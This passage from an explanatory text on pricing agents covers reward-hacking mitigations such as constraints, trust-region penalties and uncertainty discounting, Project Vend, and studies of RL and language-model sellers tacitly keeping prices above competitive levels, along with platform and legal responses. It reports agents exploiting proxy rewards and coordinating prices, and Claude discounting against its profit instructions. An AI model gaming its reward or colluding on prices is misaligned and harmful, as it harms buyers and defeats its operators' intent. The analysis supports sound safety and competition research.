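The penalty weight increases when the agent exceeds the limit and decreases when it stays below, and the step size η determines how fast the weight changes. The designer chooses the limit, which has a business meaning, and the program finds the weight.

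*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* used this method for its undercutting penalty. The daily cost was the number of rooms sold multiplied by the square of how many price steps Hotel A's price was below a reference price. In the invented example below, the reference is 140 and each step is 20. The reward is revenue divided by 100.

| Price | Rooms sold | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.04 |
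|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4.0 | 16 | 3.84 | 3.36 |
| 120 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 | 3.57 | 3.48 |
| 140 | 2 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |

At a weight of 0.01, the best price is 100, and its cost is 16. If the limit is 1 and η is 0.002, the new weight is 0.01 + 0.002 × (16 − 1), or 0.04. At that weight, the best price is 120.

That still breaks the limit, so the weight keeps rising. At about 0.27, the agent switches to 140, where the cost is zero. The weight then falls, and the agent goes back to 120. It ends up alternating between the two prices, charging 120 about a third of the time, for an average cost of exactly 1. This meets the constraint on average, but any single price that meets it would give up revenue. Guests would see the rate move up and down for no visible reason.

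A larger η brings the weight to the right value sooner but makes the swings bigger. The agent also breaks the limit while the weight is still rising, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be in a live market. An average can also hide a few very bad days, and a dispatch system could meet its limit on average waiting time by serving the city centre quickly while villages wait an hour.

The constraint can also be as badly chosen as the reward. The hotel penalty discourages low prices, so guests pay more when it works. Testing such methods is difficult because in most markets nobody knows the true objective precisely. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) avoids this problem by building a known gap between the proxy and the true reward into a small artificial task, so that it can measure exactly how much a mitigation helps.

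### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

The hotel repair is one of a group of methods that penalise an agent for moving away from a trusted policy. The designer doesn't have to list every possible exploit, because the penalty applies to any way of raising the reward that departs from that policy.

The form of the penalty matters. In another test in the hotel study, the agent received a bonus of β × ln m(a) for each price it charged, so prices Hotel B was likely to charge scored higher. The best version earned 2.3 less than Hotel B, probably because this bonus always favours the most common price. With predicted probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, an agent that always charges 120, the most likely price, averages −0.69 before multiplying by β, while one that copies the whole mixture averages −1.03. The KL divergence, by contrast, is lowest when the agent reproduces the mixture.

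The main drawback of the penalty is that the agent copies the trusted policy's mistakes. If managers have always charged too much for kettles, a strong penalty will keep the agent doing the same. If they have never charged £28, the trusted policy gives that price a probability close to zero, so the penalty for trying it is very large. A weaker penalty gives the agent more room both to improve and to exploit the reward.

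The right β depends on the reward's units. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* divides revenue by 100 in the hotel agent's reward, so selling one room adds 1.4. With undivided revenue, the same room would add 140, and a β of 30 would have a hundredth of the effect. The paper also tried adjusting β automatically and found no clear benefit.

A trusted policy can also become out of date if rivals change how they set prices, which Hotel B never did.

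### Discounting rewards that seem uncertain

A designer may not have a policy worth trusting. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes that the agent should give less weight to rewards that look unreliable. It trains several estimates of each action's value and measures how much they disagree. It also collects several ratings of the reward and measures how much the raters disagree. The score of an action is

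average value / [ 1 + λ × (α × disagreement among estimates + β × disagreement among raters) ]

where λ, α and β are weights that the designer chooses, and β has nothing to do with the hotel penalty. The agent normally takes the action with the highest score.

Singha tested this on grids with traps that gave the agent a visible reward but counted against it on the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard DQN agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes. The new method cut this by 93.6 per cent, to 274, but took two to three times as much computing to train.

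The test made the traps easier to recognise than a real flaw would be. Singha simulated three raters and made one of them much noisier at the traps (a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.2 elsewhere), so the raters' disagreement indicated where the traps were. In a smaller test without the raters, the method still reduced trap visits from about 16 to 4, so the disagreement among its own estimates helped.

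In the smaller test, the agent's average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. An agent that avoided the trap but wandered for all 40 permitted steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, would also score −4.0, so the increase doesn't show that the agent learned to reach the goal. However, Singha reports an average visible return of 9.1, which would fit an agent that did reach the goal, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

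A seller using this formula could end up with a different price just by changing the currency unit. Suppose one price has an expected profit of £10 with a combined, weighted disagreement of £0.10, and another has an expected profit of £12 with £0.30. The scores are 9.09 and 9.23, so the second price wins. If the seller records the same amounts in pence and leaves the weights unchanged, the scores are 90.9 and 38.7, and the first price wins. The formula also works badly when an action is expected to lose money. An expected loss of £10 with no disagreement scores −10, but the same loss with a disagreement of 1 scores −5, so the agent prefers the loss it is less sure about. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score assume that the expected value is positive.

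A more basic problem is that a reward can be wrong even when its value is certain. The mug seller's accounts record today's profit to the penny, and everyone who checks them will agree on the figure, so no estimate of uncertainty would reveal that charging £12 drives customers away.

### Fairness terms

None of these methods helps people whose interests are left out of the reward. A designer can add a term for those interests, but must first decide what counts as fair.

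In an invented example, 60 business travellers would each pay up to £100 for a train journey, and 40 students would each pay up to £40. The train has room for everyone.

| Fares | Revenue | Who travels |
|---|---|---|
| £100 for all | £6,000 | Business travellers only |
| £40 for all | £4,000 | Everyone |
| £100, or £40 for students | £7,600 | Everyone |

If the agent must charge everyone the same fare, it chooses £100 and the students stay at home. The operator could add a bonus to the reward for every student who travels. A bonus of £49 per student doesn't change the fare, because it adds £1,960 and lowering the fare costs £2,000. With a bonus of £51, the agent lowers the fare to £40 for everyone. The students now travel, but they pay the most they were willing to. The business travellers save £60 each, so they gain more from the policy than the students it was meant to help.

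If the agent can offer a student fare, it will do so without any bonus. Suppose the operator then decides that different fares are unfair and subtracts £30 from the reward for every pound of difference. The £1,800 penalty is more than the £1,600 the student fare brings in, so the agent goes back to charging everyone £100, which prices the students out again. Equal fares and equal access are both reasonable ideas of fairness, but in this example penalising unequal fares reduces access.

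Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues measured fairness between firms by how equal the rail operators' profits were, on a scale where 1 means perfect equality. They did not include this measure in the reward, but they compared agents rewarded with their own profit and agents rewarded with the operators' combined profit. The last column gives the simulator's measure of how much passengers benefit from their journeys.

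| Reward | Total profit | Equality among operators | Passenger benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 7,884 | 0.756 | 8.41 |
| Combined profit | 10,268 | 0.897 | 5.27 |

Sharing the reward made the operators more equal and more profitable but left passengers worse off. A company that reports a fairer outcome should therefore say which groups it is fairer to. Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues note that legal limits on coordinating prices would often rule out sharing rewards.

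Fairness terms also need data about passengers. To reward student journeys, the operator has to know which passengers are students, and other travellers have a reason to pose as students. If the agent can influence who counts as a student, for example by making the discount hard to find, the fairness term becomes another proxy it can exploit.

### Language models that run a shop

A language model can set prices without any training on the shop's results. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests whether a language model can run a simulated vending machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In Project Vend, also in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Anthropic's model Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

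Claude had instructions to make a profit, but the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to staff who asked. Anthropic suggested that Claude's general training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

This failure differed from the hotel agent's because nobody trained Claude on the shop's profit, so it could not have learned to exploit that reward. Its habits came from earlier training for other purposes, and the instruction to seek profit conflicted with them. The model also dates from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current one would do.

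A shopkeeper who uses such a model usually can't change how it was trained, and so can't add penalties or fairness terms to the reward, but limits on actions still work. If the shop's software had rejected any price below cost, Claude could not have sold the cubes at a loss, whatever its customers said.

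## When sellers' agents learn to keep prices high

A pricing agent that is rewarded for its owner's profit and learns well will serve its owner, but buyers may end up paying more. When every seller in a market uses such an agent, the agents can learn to keep prices above the competitive price without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. The two Q-learning pricebots of 2000 were an early example.

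Researchers have since reproduced this effect many times in one standard simulated market. They still disagree about what keeps prices high and whether the result applies to newer learning methods and real sellers.

### The repeated pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products. In each period they set their prices at the same moment, buyers choose, and each seller collects its profit. Then they do it again, with no fixed end. Many recent studies use the version in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Each unit costs the seller 1. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

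q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ]

The 1 in the denominator accounts for people who buy from neither seller. A seller that charges more than its rival loses customers, but not all of them, because some people prefer its product. The table shows three cases.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
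| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

When both sellers charge 1.473, neither can gain by changing only its own price. A single owner of both products would charge the monopoly price of 1.925, which earns each seller about 50% more profit if both charge it. But if B charges 1.925, A can earn even more by cutting its price to 1.66, so the sellers wouldn't both charge the monopoly price if they competed only once. In a repeated game, A also has to consider what B will charge afterwards.

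Researchers measure how far profits have moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level with a profit-gain index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose both sellers charge 1.775 and so earn 0.322 each. The index is (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or 0.87. Some studies use prices instead of profits in the same formula, which gives (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.67. The two versions differ because profit changes little as the price approaches the monopoly level. An index of 0.67 in one study can therefore describe the same market as 0.87 in another.

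### What table-based agents learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning agent with its own table and rewarded the agent with that seller's profit. The agents could choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 225 states and each table had 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The agents tried random prices often at first and less as training went on. Training stopped once neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Reaching that point took a million periods or more.

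The agents ended with a profit-gain index of about 0.85. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one agent to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price in response, and then both prices returned to their previous levels.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated this work with 1,024 pairs of agents and found the same pattern. Prices averaged about 1.775 before one agent cut its price. The rival's price then fell by 0.303 on average, almost exactly to the competitive price. In 98 per cent of pairs, prices returned to their earlier level or cycle, on average within five periods. The agent that undercut gained 0.035 in the first period and lost a discounted 0.208 over the following periods. The cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

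Calvano and colleagues interpreted the response as a reward-punishment scheme, in which each agent has learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it. This matters because many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that such a scheme protects. By that definition, two agents that charge too much because they learned badly are not colluding, even though their customers pay just as much. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against conflating the two cases, but like many studies it uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level.

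### Whether the agents really punish undercutting

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso doubt that the agents learned to punish anything. They stopped the trained agents from learning further and forced one to raise its price to the monopoly level for a single period. This benefits the other agent by sending it customers, but in 960 of the 1,024 pairs that agent cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then returned to their previous level. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response in this market. It doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, since a strict one could punish any departure from the usual price, but it is hard to see why a seller would punish a rival for charging more.

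Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a simpler explanation than punishment for why prices recover after a seller undercuts. Once the policies are frozen, each of the 225 pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually settle at a fixed level or in a cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, prices settled at the same level or in the same cycle from every possible starting point. They would therefore recover from any disturbance, whether or not anyone had undercut. Even agents with random tables returned to their previous prices 70 per cent of the time, taking 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for trained agents. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but the return alone isn't evidence of punishment.

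The researchers also matched each agent with an opponent that did punish undercutting. It started at a high price and switched permanently to the competitive price if the agent undercut it. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had done so and lost the high profits for good. The agents' tables were large enough to hold a better policy than the one they had learned. The researchers showed this by writing one by hand that punished undercutting and then returned to a high price.

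Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's most damaging result is that a trained agent can be exploited by a seller that knows its whole table. A one-period price cut usually fails, but such a seller could plan a sequence of prices around the agent's reactions. They calculated the best such plan for every agent and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. They conclude that prices stayed high because the agents had stopped exploring before they found these plans, not because undercutting could never be profitable.

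A real firm might find it hard to make the extra 17.5 per cent, because it wouldn't have its rival's table and a rival that was still learning might respond differently. When the researchers trained five pairs for longer, using the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their runs reached an equilibrium along the path that prices normally took, and they didn't claim that their agents had learned perfect strategies.

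In both studies, prices are well above the competitive level, and a single price cut usually loses money. It is unclear whether each agent has learned a general rule for deterring its rivals from cutting prices.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learning sellers whose prices can stay high forever without any punishment, so a test that looks for punishment would miss them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying an algorithm commits a seller to a way of responding, and that this commitment lets prices rise.

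Whether prices stay high also depends on how agents update their estimates. Suppose both agents charge 1.925. An ordinary Q-learning agent learns that 1.925 earns 0.337, but learns nothing about other prices. If it could also work out that 1.66 would have earned 0.412, it would soon start undercutting. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted agents updated their estimates for every price in this way. This requires agents to have a reasonable model of demand.

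The number of available prices also seems to matter. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 100, their price-based index fell from 0.64 to 0.24, and with 200 prices it was 0.23. Sellers with finer price lists might compete harder, but the lower prices may be partly a result of too little training. A table for 200 prices has eight million entries, and these agents trained for only two million periods, so they could not have tried most of the entries.

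### Whether deep agents do the same

Calvano and colleagues suggested that more sophisticated agents might learn to collude faster. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) found in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning agents mostly competed harder instead. They tested pairs of identical agents in the standard market and in two others where the products were the same and buyers chose the cheaper one. The table gives the approximate profit-gain index over the last 10,000 periods, for 20 runs of each pairing.

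| Market | Table-based Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents use their experience. A table-based agent updates an estimate after every period, so it can quickly settle on a high price that has just worked well. DQN's random sampling of past periods breaks up such runs of success, and PPO's small policy changes keep it from settling so quickly. However, PPO doesn't always compete prices down, as its result in the market with limited capacity shows.

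Deep agents also did well against a table-based agent that had already finished training. The table-based agent kept charging about 1.75 to 1.8, while the deep agents undercut it at about 1.6 and earned more than a monopolist's profit per product. The contest was uneven because the table-based agent could no longer learn. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reviews earlier experiments by Hettich that found a similar result. A version of DQN exploited a table-based Q-learning agent, which learned more slowly. Two such DQN agents colluded sooner than table-based agents do but ended with lower profits.

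Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, also found that deep agents could collude sooner. Frick's soft actor-critic agents could charge any price within a range and aimed to maximise undiscounted average profit. After 50,000 periods, the profit-gain index averaged about 0.30 over 100 runs and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. This average is well below the 0.85 of Calvano and colleagues' agents, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that deep agents usually earn less than table-based ones. The two studies of deep agents differ on whether such agents can learn to punish undercutting.

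Frick tested this by forcing one agent to make the most profitable one-period price cut. In 36 per cent of tests, the cut was unprofitable overall. The rival lowered its price in the next period, and then the two agents raised their prices together in small steps, as expected under a punishment scheme. In most of the other tests the cut was profitable, but the gain was typically only a few hundredths of a per cent.

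The 36 per cent figure is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41 per cent of cuts already failed to raise profits. No cut from the competitive price can raise profits, whatever the rival does afterwards, so an unprofitable cut doesn't prove that the agents are colluding. The way prices moved after each cut is better evidence, but Frick reports it only for runs in which the cut failed to raise profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested every possible plan for exploiting their table-based agents, but Frick didn't run an equivalent test.

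Frick's agents learned much faster. If sellers change prices every hour, 50,000 periods take about six years and a million take more than a century. Six years is still a long time for a firm to wait for its software to become profitable. Adding a third seller reduced the average index to about 0.25, and with a fourth, the agents took about twice as long to learn to punish undercutting.

The studies contradict each other most directly on PPO. PPO agents had an index near zero in Deng and colleagues' standard market, but Frick reports in a footnote that PPO agents passed 0.8 within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what their rival did.

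Several differences in design could explain this. Deng and colleagues limited PPO to 15 prices and measured its profits at the end of 100,000 periods, by which time a pair of agents might have competed away high prices they charged earlier. Their agents also discounted future profits, unlike Frick's main agents, and were still exploring when their profits were measured. Frick turned exploration off before testing the main agents. Researchers could settle the matter by running the same PPO program in both set-ups and changing one feature at a time.

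Learning from stored experience can't be the whole explanation. Soft actor-critic does this, as DQN does, yet some of Frick's agents learned to punish undercutting.

What the agents can observe may affect prices as much as how they learn. When Deng and colleagues let table-based agents see only their own last price, prices settled near the competitive level. Prices stayed higher when the agents could also see their rival's last price. Even with rivals' prices hidden, agents that remembered their own last three prices charged more than those that remembered only one.

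### Agents that meet unfamiliar rivals

In most of these experiments, the agents trained together for a very long time. A real seller is more likely to train its agent on past data or in a simulator, then deploy it against rivals it has not trained with.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, with learning switched off. Their price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so nearly all of the coordination disappeared. The result was the same when both agents had previously settled on the same price, because each had learned to respond only to its old partner. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar test but let the agents keep learning. Their profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

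Whether real sellers would reach that point depends on which agents they choose to release. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, modelled this choice as a game. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs and sorted them by their profit with their training partner and by how well they held up against an opponent that tried to exploit them. Each seller then chose a type of policy and a learning rate, and its agent played against an unfamiliar rival for 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

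In one Nash equilibrium among these choices, both sellers released a policy that cooperated well but was easy to exploit, and gave it a high learning rate so that it could adapt quickly. The index reached about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the sellers mixed different policies and the index reached about 0.50. Pairs that had trained together scored above 0.80 with little or no further learning. Coordination was weaker between agents that had not trained together, but it came back within months.

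It came back less strongly when the agents started with more pessimistic estimates of what they could earn or had only 3,000 periods to adapt. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats among the trained pairs, which supports the doubts about punishment.

Differences in cost did more to restore competition. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, collusion did not last. The cheaper seller did better by releasing an agent that competed hard, and its rival had to defend itself. Calvano and colleagues reported an index of 0.76 even when one seller's costs were twice the other's, but their two agents used the same learning settings. Collusion looks less likely when each firm can choose the learning settings that suit it best.

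Firms might also choose to learn slowly. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, the faster learner got the better price. But Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) show in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* that a seller can earn more by learning slowly when two sellers' agents are moving down from high prices. In their example, each seller earns 8 if both charge a high price and −1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other earns −3.

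Cutting the price always raises an agent's profit, so both agents eventually learn to do it, but the gain is only 1 when the rival's price is high and 2 when it is low. If one agent cuts its price sooner, the other gains more from following and learns to do so faster. A firm whose rival learns at a rate of 1 does best by learning at a rate of about 0.91. In markets where a price cut adds more to profit when the rival's price is high than when it is low, a firm always does better by learning faster. This mathematical model has only two prices, but it shows that buyers can pay high prices for a long time even if the agents are certain to compete eventually.

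### Language models as sellers

Language models can set sensible prices without a million periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard two-seller market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it a record of recent periods and its own short notes.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the results for pricing agents built on GPT-4. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, although the agents couldn't communicate and their instructions didn't mention coordination. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices rose. The agents' notes often included concerns about price wars. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how current models would behave.

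Lee tested newer models and also put different models in the same market, since competing firms may buy their software from different companies. The market had four sellers instead of two, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee used small, cheap models from four developers, set to the lowest reasoning level available: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee ran each combination of sellers 20 times for 200 periods, and the table covers the last 50 periods of each run.

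| Sellers | Average price | Profit-gain index | Runs near monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 19 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 3 |

The GPT sellers had the highest average price in the table, even though their negative index looks like a sign of fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that most buyers bought nothing. Buyers did worse than they would have under a cartel, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Anyone who uses the profit-gain index to protect buyers should check prices as well.

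Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in those runs the price stayed there, leaving each seller with less than half the competitive profit. The agents' notes described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium. Lee cautions that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

In mixed markets, the seller that keeps prices high may not be the one that benefits. Gemini tended to settle at the highest price, and rivals priced a few cents below it and took some of its customers. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

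After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price only 22 per cent of the time and Claude 18 per cent. Punishments would also be rare under a perfect punishment scheme, because the threat would deter sellers from undercutting. But here rivals did undercut and usually went unpunished, so high prices among language models don't seem to depend much on punishment either.

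Lee's results, including the last row of the table, are weak evidence that a variety of models keeps prices low, though Deng and colleagues also suggest that a mix of learning methods encourages competition. The market with one of each model had an index 0.38 lower than the average for the four single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing seven mixed markets (p = 0.117). None of the other six differences was significant either, and the market with two Geminis and two Claudes had a higher index than the market with either model alone. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could also be due to chance.

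Experience may also affect how language models set prices. Luo and colleagues gave some models a record of earlier play. Those with a more collusive history tended to keep prices high, or to raise them again after being exploited by a rival.

### Evidence from real sellers

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which started using pricing software around 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied changes in their margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel. Deng and colleagues report that the average increase in margins was 9 per cent in an early version of the study.

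The average covers markets with very different results. Frick reports that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but didn't change significantly when a station adopted it alone. Lee notes that in areas with just two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted it. The price drivers pay rises by a much smaller percentage than the margin. If a station makes 9 cents on a litre that sells for €1.80, increasing that margin by a third adds 3 cents, or less than 2 per cent, to the price.

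This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. *Learning to Charge More* notes that margins rose only in markets with more than one station. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations with no local rivals should have gained too. Margins also rose gradually, over about two years, which would fit programs that were learning to keep prices high.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the programs were learning. Assad and colleagues couldn't see which algorithms were in use, and they had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. The programs would also have had fewer periods to learn in than the simulated agents. Petrol prices changed about once an hour, so two years amount to roughly 17,500 periods. That is a small fraction of what Calvano and colleagues' agents needed,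 and about a third of the 50,000 periods in Frick's experiments. If the stations' programs did learn by trial and error, they must have learned faster than these agents or started with some training.

Simpler software could also have raised margins. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices can rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. A seller has less reason to cut its price if it knows a rival's program will match the cut within minutes, and a program can do that without learning. Margins could also have risen because competing stations bought their software from the same company. *Learning to Charge More* cites work by Harrington showing that the most profitable design for such a supplier raises industry profits and leaves consumers worse off.

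Automatic repricing was already widespread on Amazon by 2016, and Musolff (2022) found patterns in sellers' price changes that are consistent with tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. But a seller can produce such patterns with a fixed rule it wrote itself, so this evidence doesn't show that pricing agents learned to collude either. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning, the method used in most of the simulations, is widespread in real pricing.

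More price data wouldn't necessarily settle the question. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could tell what their agents had learned only because they could stop the training, force a price change and pair the agents with others they hadn't trained with. Sales records show how sellers' programs responded to the prices rivals charged, but not how they would have responded to different prices. To find out, researchers would need to run the programs themselves, and firms rarely disclose how they work.

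## Rules that platforms and the law set for pricing agents

Price records rarely show why agents charge what they do, but a platform can change what the agents learn without knowing the reason. It decides which sellers each shopper sees, so it can make a price cut more rewarding. Competition law, by contrast, usually requires proof that sellers agreed on something.

### Steering shoppers towards cheaper sellers

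*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tests two display rules in the standard two-seller market, using table-based Q-learning agents with a discount factor of 0.95. The simpler rule, price-directed prominence, shows some shoppers only the seller with the lowest price.

If sellers compete, this rule drives prices down to cost. Shoppers lose some variety, but in theory they still gain as long as the platform shows more than about 37 per cent of the products. The rule fails if patient sellers collude. A seller that undercuts its rival wins every steered shopper today, but the rival can undercut it tomorrow and leave it with none. This threat keeps prices high, and shoppers also have less choice.

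The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, weakens that threat. The seller that wins the display slot keeps it unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount.

Suppose the cushion is 0.3, every shopper sees one seller, and each unit costs the seller 1. By Johnson and colleagues' formulas, a seller that has the slot to itself at the monopoly price of 1.80 earns about 0.552 a period, so two colluding sellers who take turns average 0.276 each. If one of them undercuts slightly, takes the slot and then lowers its price to 1.30, the other can win the slot back only by charging less than 1, which is below cost. The undercutter then earns about 0.283 in every later period, which is more than the 0.276 it averaged by colluding, so undercutting is more profitable however patient the sellers are.

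Without steering, the agents charged 1.68 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The table shows how each rule changed prices and consumer surplus, which is the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, including the value of having a choice.

| Rule | Products | Price | Consumer surplus | Learning settings in which shoppers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Fairly different | −7% | −7% | 13% |
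| Simple | Close substitutes | −8% | +35% | 83% |
| Dynamic | Fairly different | −18% | +25% | 68% |
| Dynamic | Close substitutes | −15% | +75% | 80% |

The price and surplus figures slightly favour the dynamic rule, because all shoppers were steered under the simple rule, while the dynamic rule used whichever share performed best (96 or 99 per cent). The last column is a fairer comparison, with 70 per cent of shoppers steered in each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. With three sellers of fairly different products, the simple rule helped shoppers in none of these combinations and the dynamic rule helped in 97.8 per cent.

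In the version published in 2023, Johnson and colleagues write that the dynamic rule succeeds because it stops agents from splitting the profit by taking turns serving the market.

### Rules that agents can learn from

A rule that works in theory can still be hard for an agent to learn from. When the platform steered every shopper under the dynamic rule, prices jumped back up. The hidden seller then sold nothing across a wide range of prices, so its agent could not tell better prices from worse ones, like the freight agents whose bids all failed. Leaving a few shoppers unsteered fixed this. Making the cushion too large caused a similar problem.

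The results also depended on what the agents could observe. At first they saw only the previous period's prices. When Johnson and colleagues also let them see which seller held the slot, the best gain in consumer surplus for fairly different products rose from 25 to 50 per cent. A platform that uses such a rule therefore has good reason to tell sellers how it works.

At a discount factor of 0.99, no level of steering under the dynamic rule helped shoppers, although in theory the rule should work however patient the sellers are. This is a serious limitation, because an agent that reprices every few minutes should hardly discount the next period. The model also leaves out product quality, and sellers that compete for a slot on price alone might offer worse products.

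A platform could instead train its own agent to choose which sellers to display. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), the platform's agent is trained to maximise consumer surplus, taking into account how Q-learning sellers will respond to its rule. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) extends this to sellers whose costs vary, so one display rule has to work under several cost conditions. The platform has to try each candidate rule on sellers that learn in response to it, which is practical in a simulator but slow in a real market. A commercial platform might also prefer to reward its agent for earning commission rather than for consumer surplus.

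### When a platform paid by commission gains

Lower prices don't necessarily bring the platform more commission. In the standard market, cutting both prices by 12 per cent, from 1.68 to 1.47, would raise the share of shoppers who buy from 88 to 94 per cent, too little to make up for the lower price. Revenue per shopper fell under both rules in all of Johnson and colleagues' main simulations, so the platform could gain only if better deals attracted more shoppers.

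With close substitutes and 70 per cent of shoppers steered, the simple rule raised consumer surplus by about 20 per cent. A platform that takes a share of revenue would break even if this attracted 5.9 per cent more shoppers. One that charges a flat fee per sale would need only 0.64 per cent more, because its fee does not fall with the price. For fairly different products under the dynamic rule, a platform that takes a share of revenue would need 2 per cent more shoppers for every 1 per cent rise in consumer surplus, which seems hard to achieve.

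Sellers' costs can change this result. Johnson and colleagues' *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023) shows that a seller with a unit cost of c, on a platform that takes a share r of revenue, sets prices as if its cost were

c / (1 − r)

A kettle that costs the seller £20 has an effective cost of £22.22 when the platform takes a 10 per cent commission. If the effective cost is high enough, even competing sellers charge more than the price that would bring in the most revenue, so the simple rule raises the platform's commission income as well as helping shoppers. If the cost is close to zero, as for a downloaded game, competition for the slot can push both the price and the commission income close to zero.

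When sellers collude fully, the simple rule always reduces the platform's commission, but the dynamic rule can raise it, for example with two sellers and high costs. A platform therefore can't judge from its own revenue when steering would help shoppers, and it may have the least reason to try the simple rule where sellers already collude.

### Why "agreement" is a poor fit

Competition law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibits sellers from agreeing on prices. EU and UK law also prohibits "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. But two neighbouring petrol stations may watch each other's signs and keep their prices high, as long as each decides independently.

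Courts look for evidence of an agreement, such as messages or meetings. This works when people collude and use software only to carry out their plan, because the software doesn't change how the law applies. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had used repricing software to keep to an agreement not to undercut each other on Amazon.

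Agents that learn high prices independently, as in the experiments on collusion, leave no such evidence. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm is responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, much as it is for an employee's conduct. But this responsibility doesn't establish that two independently trained agents have agreed to anything.

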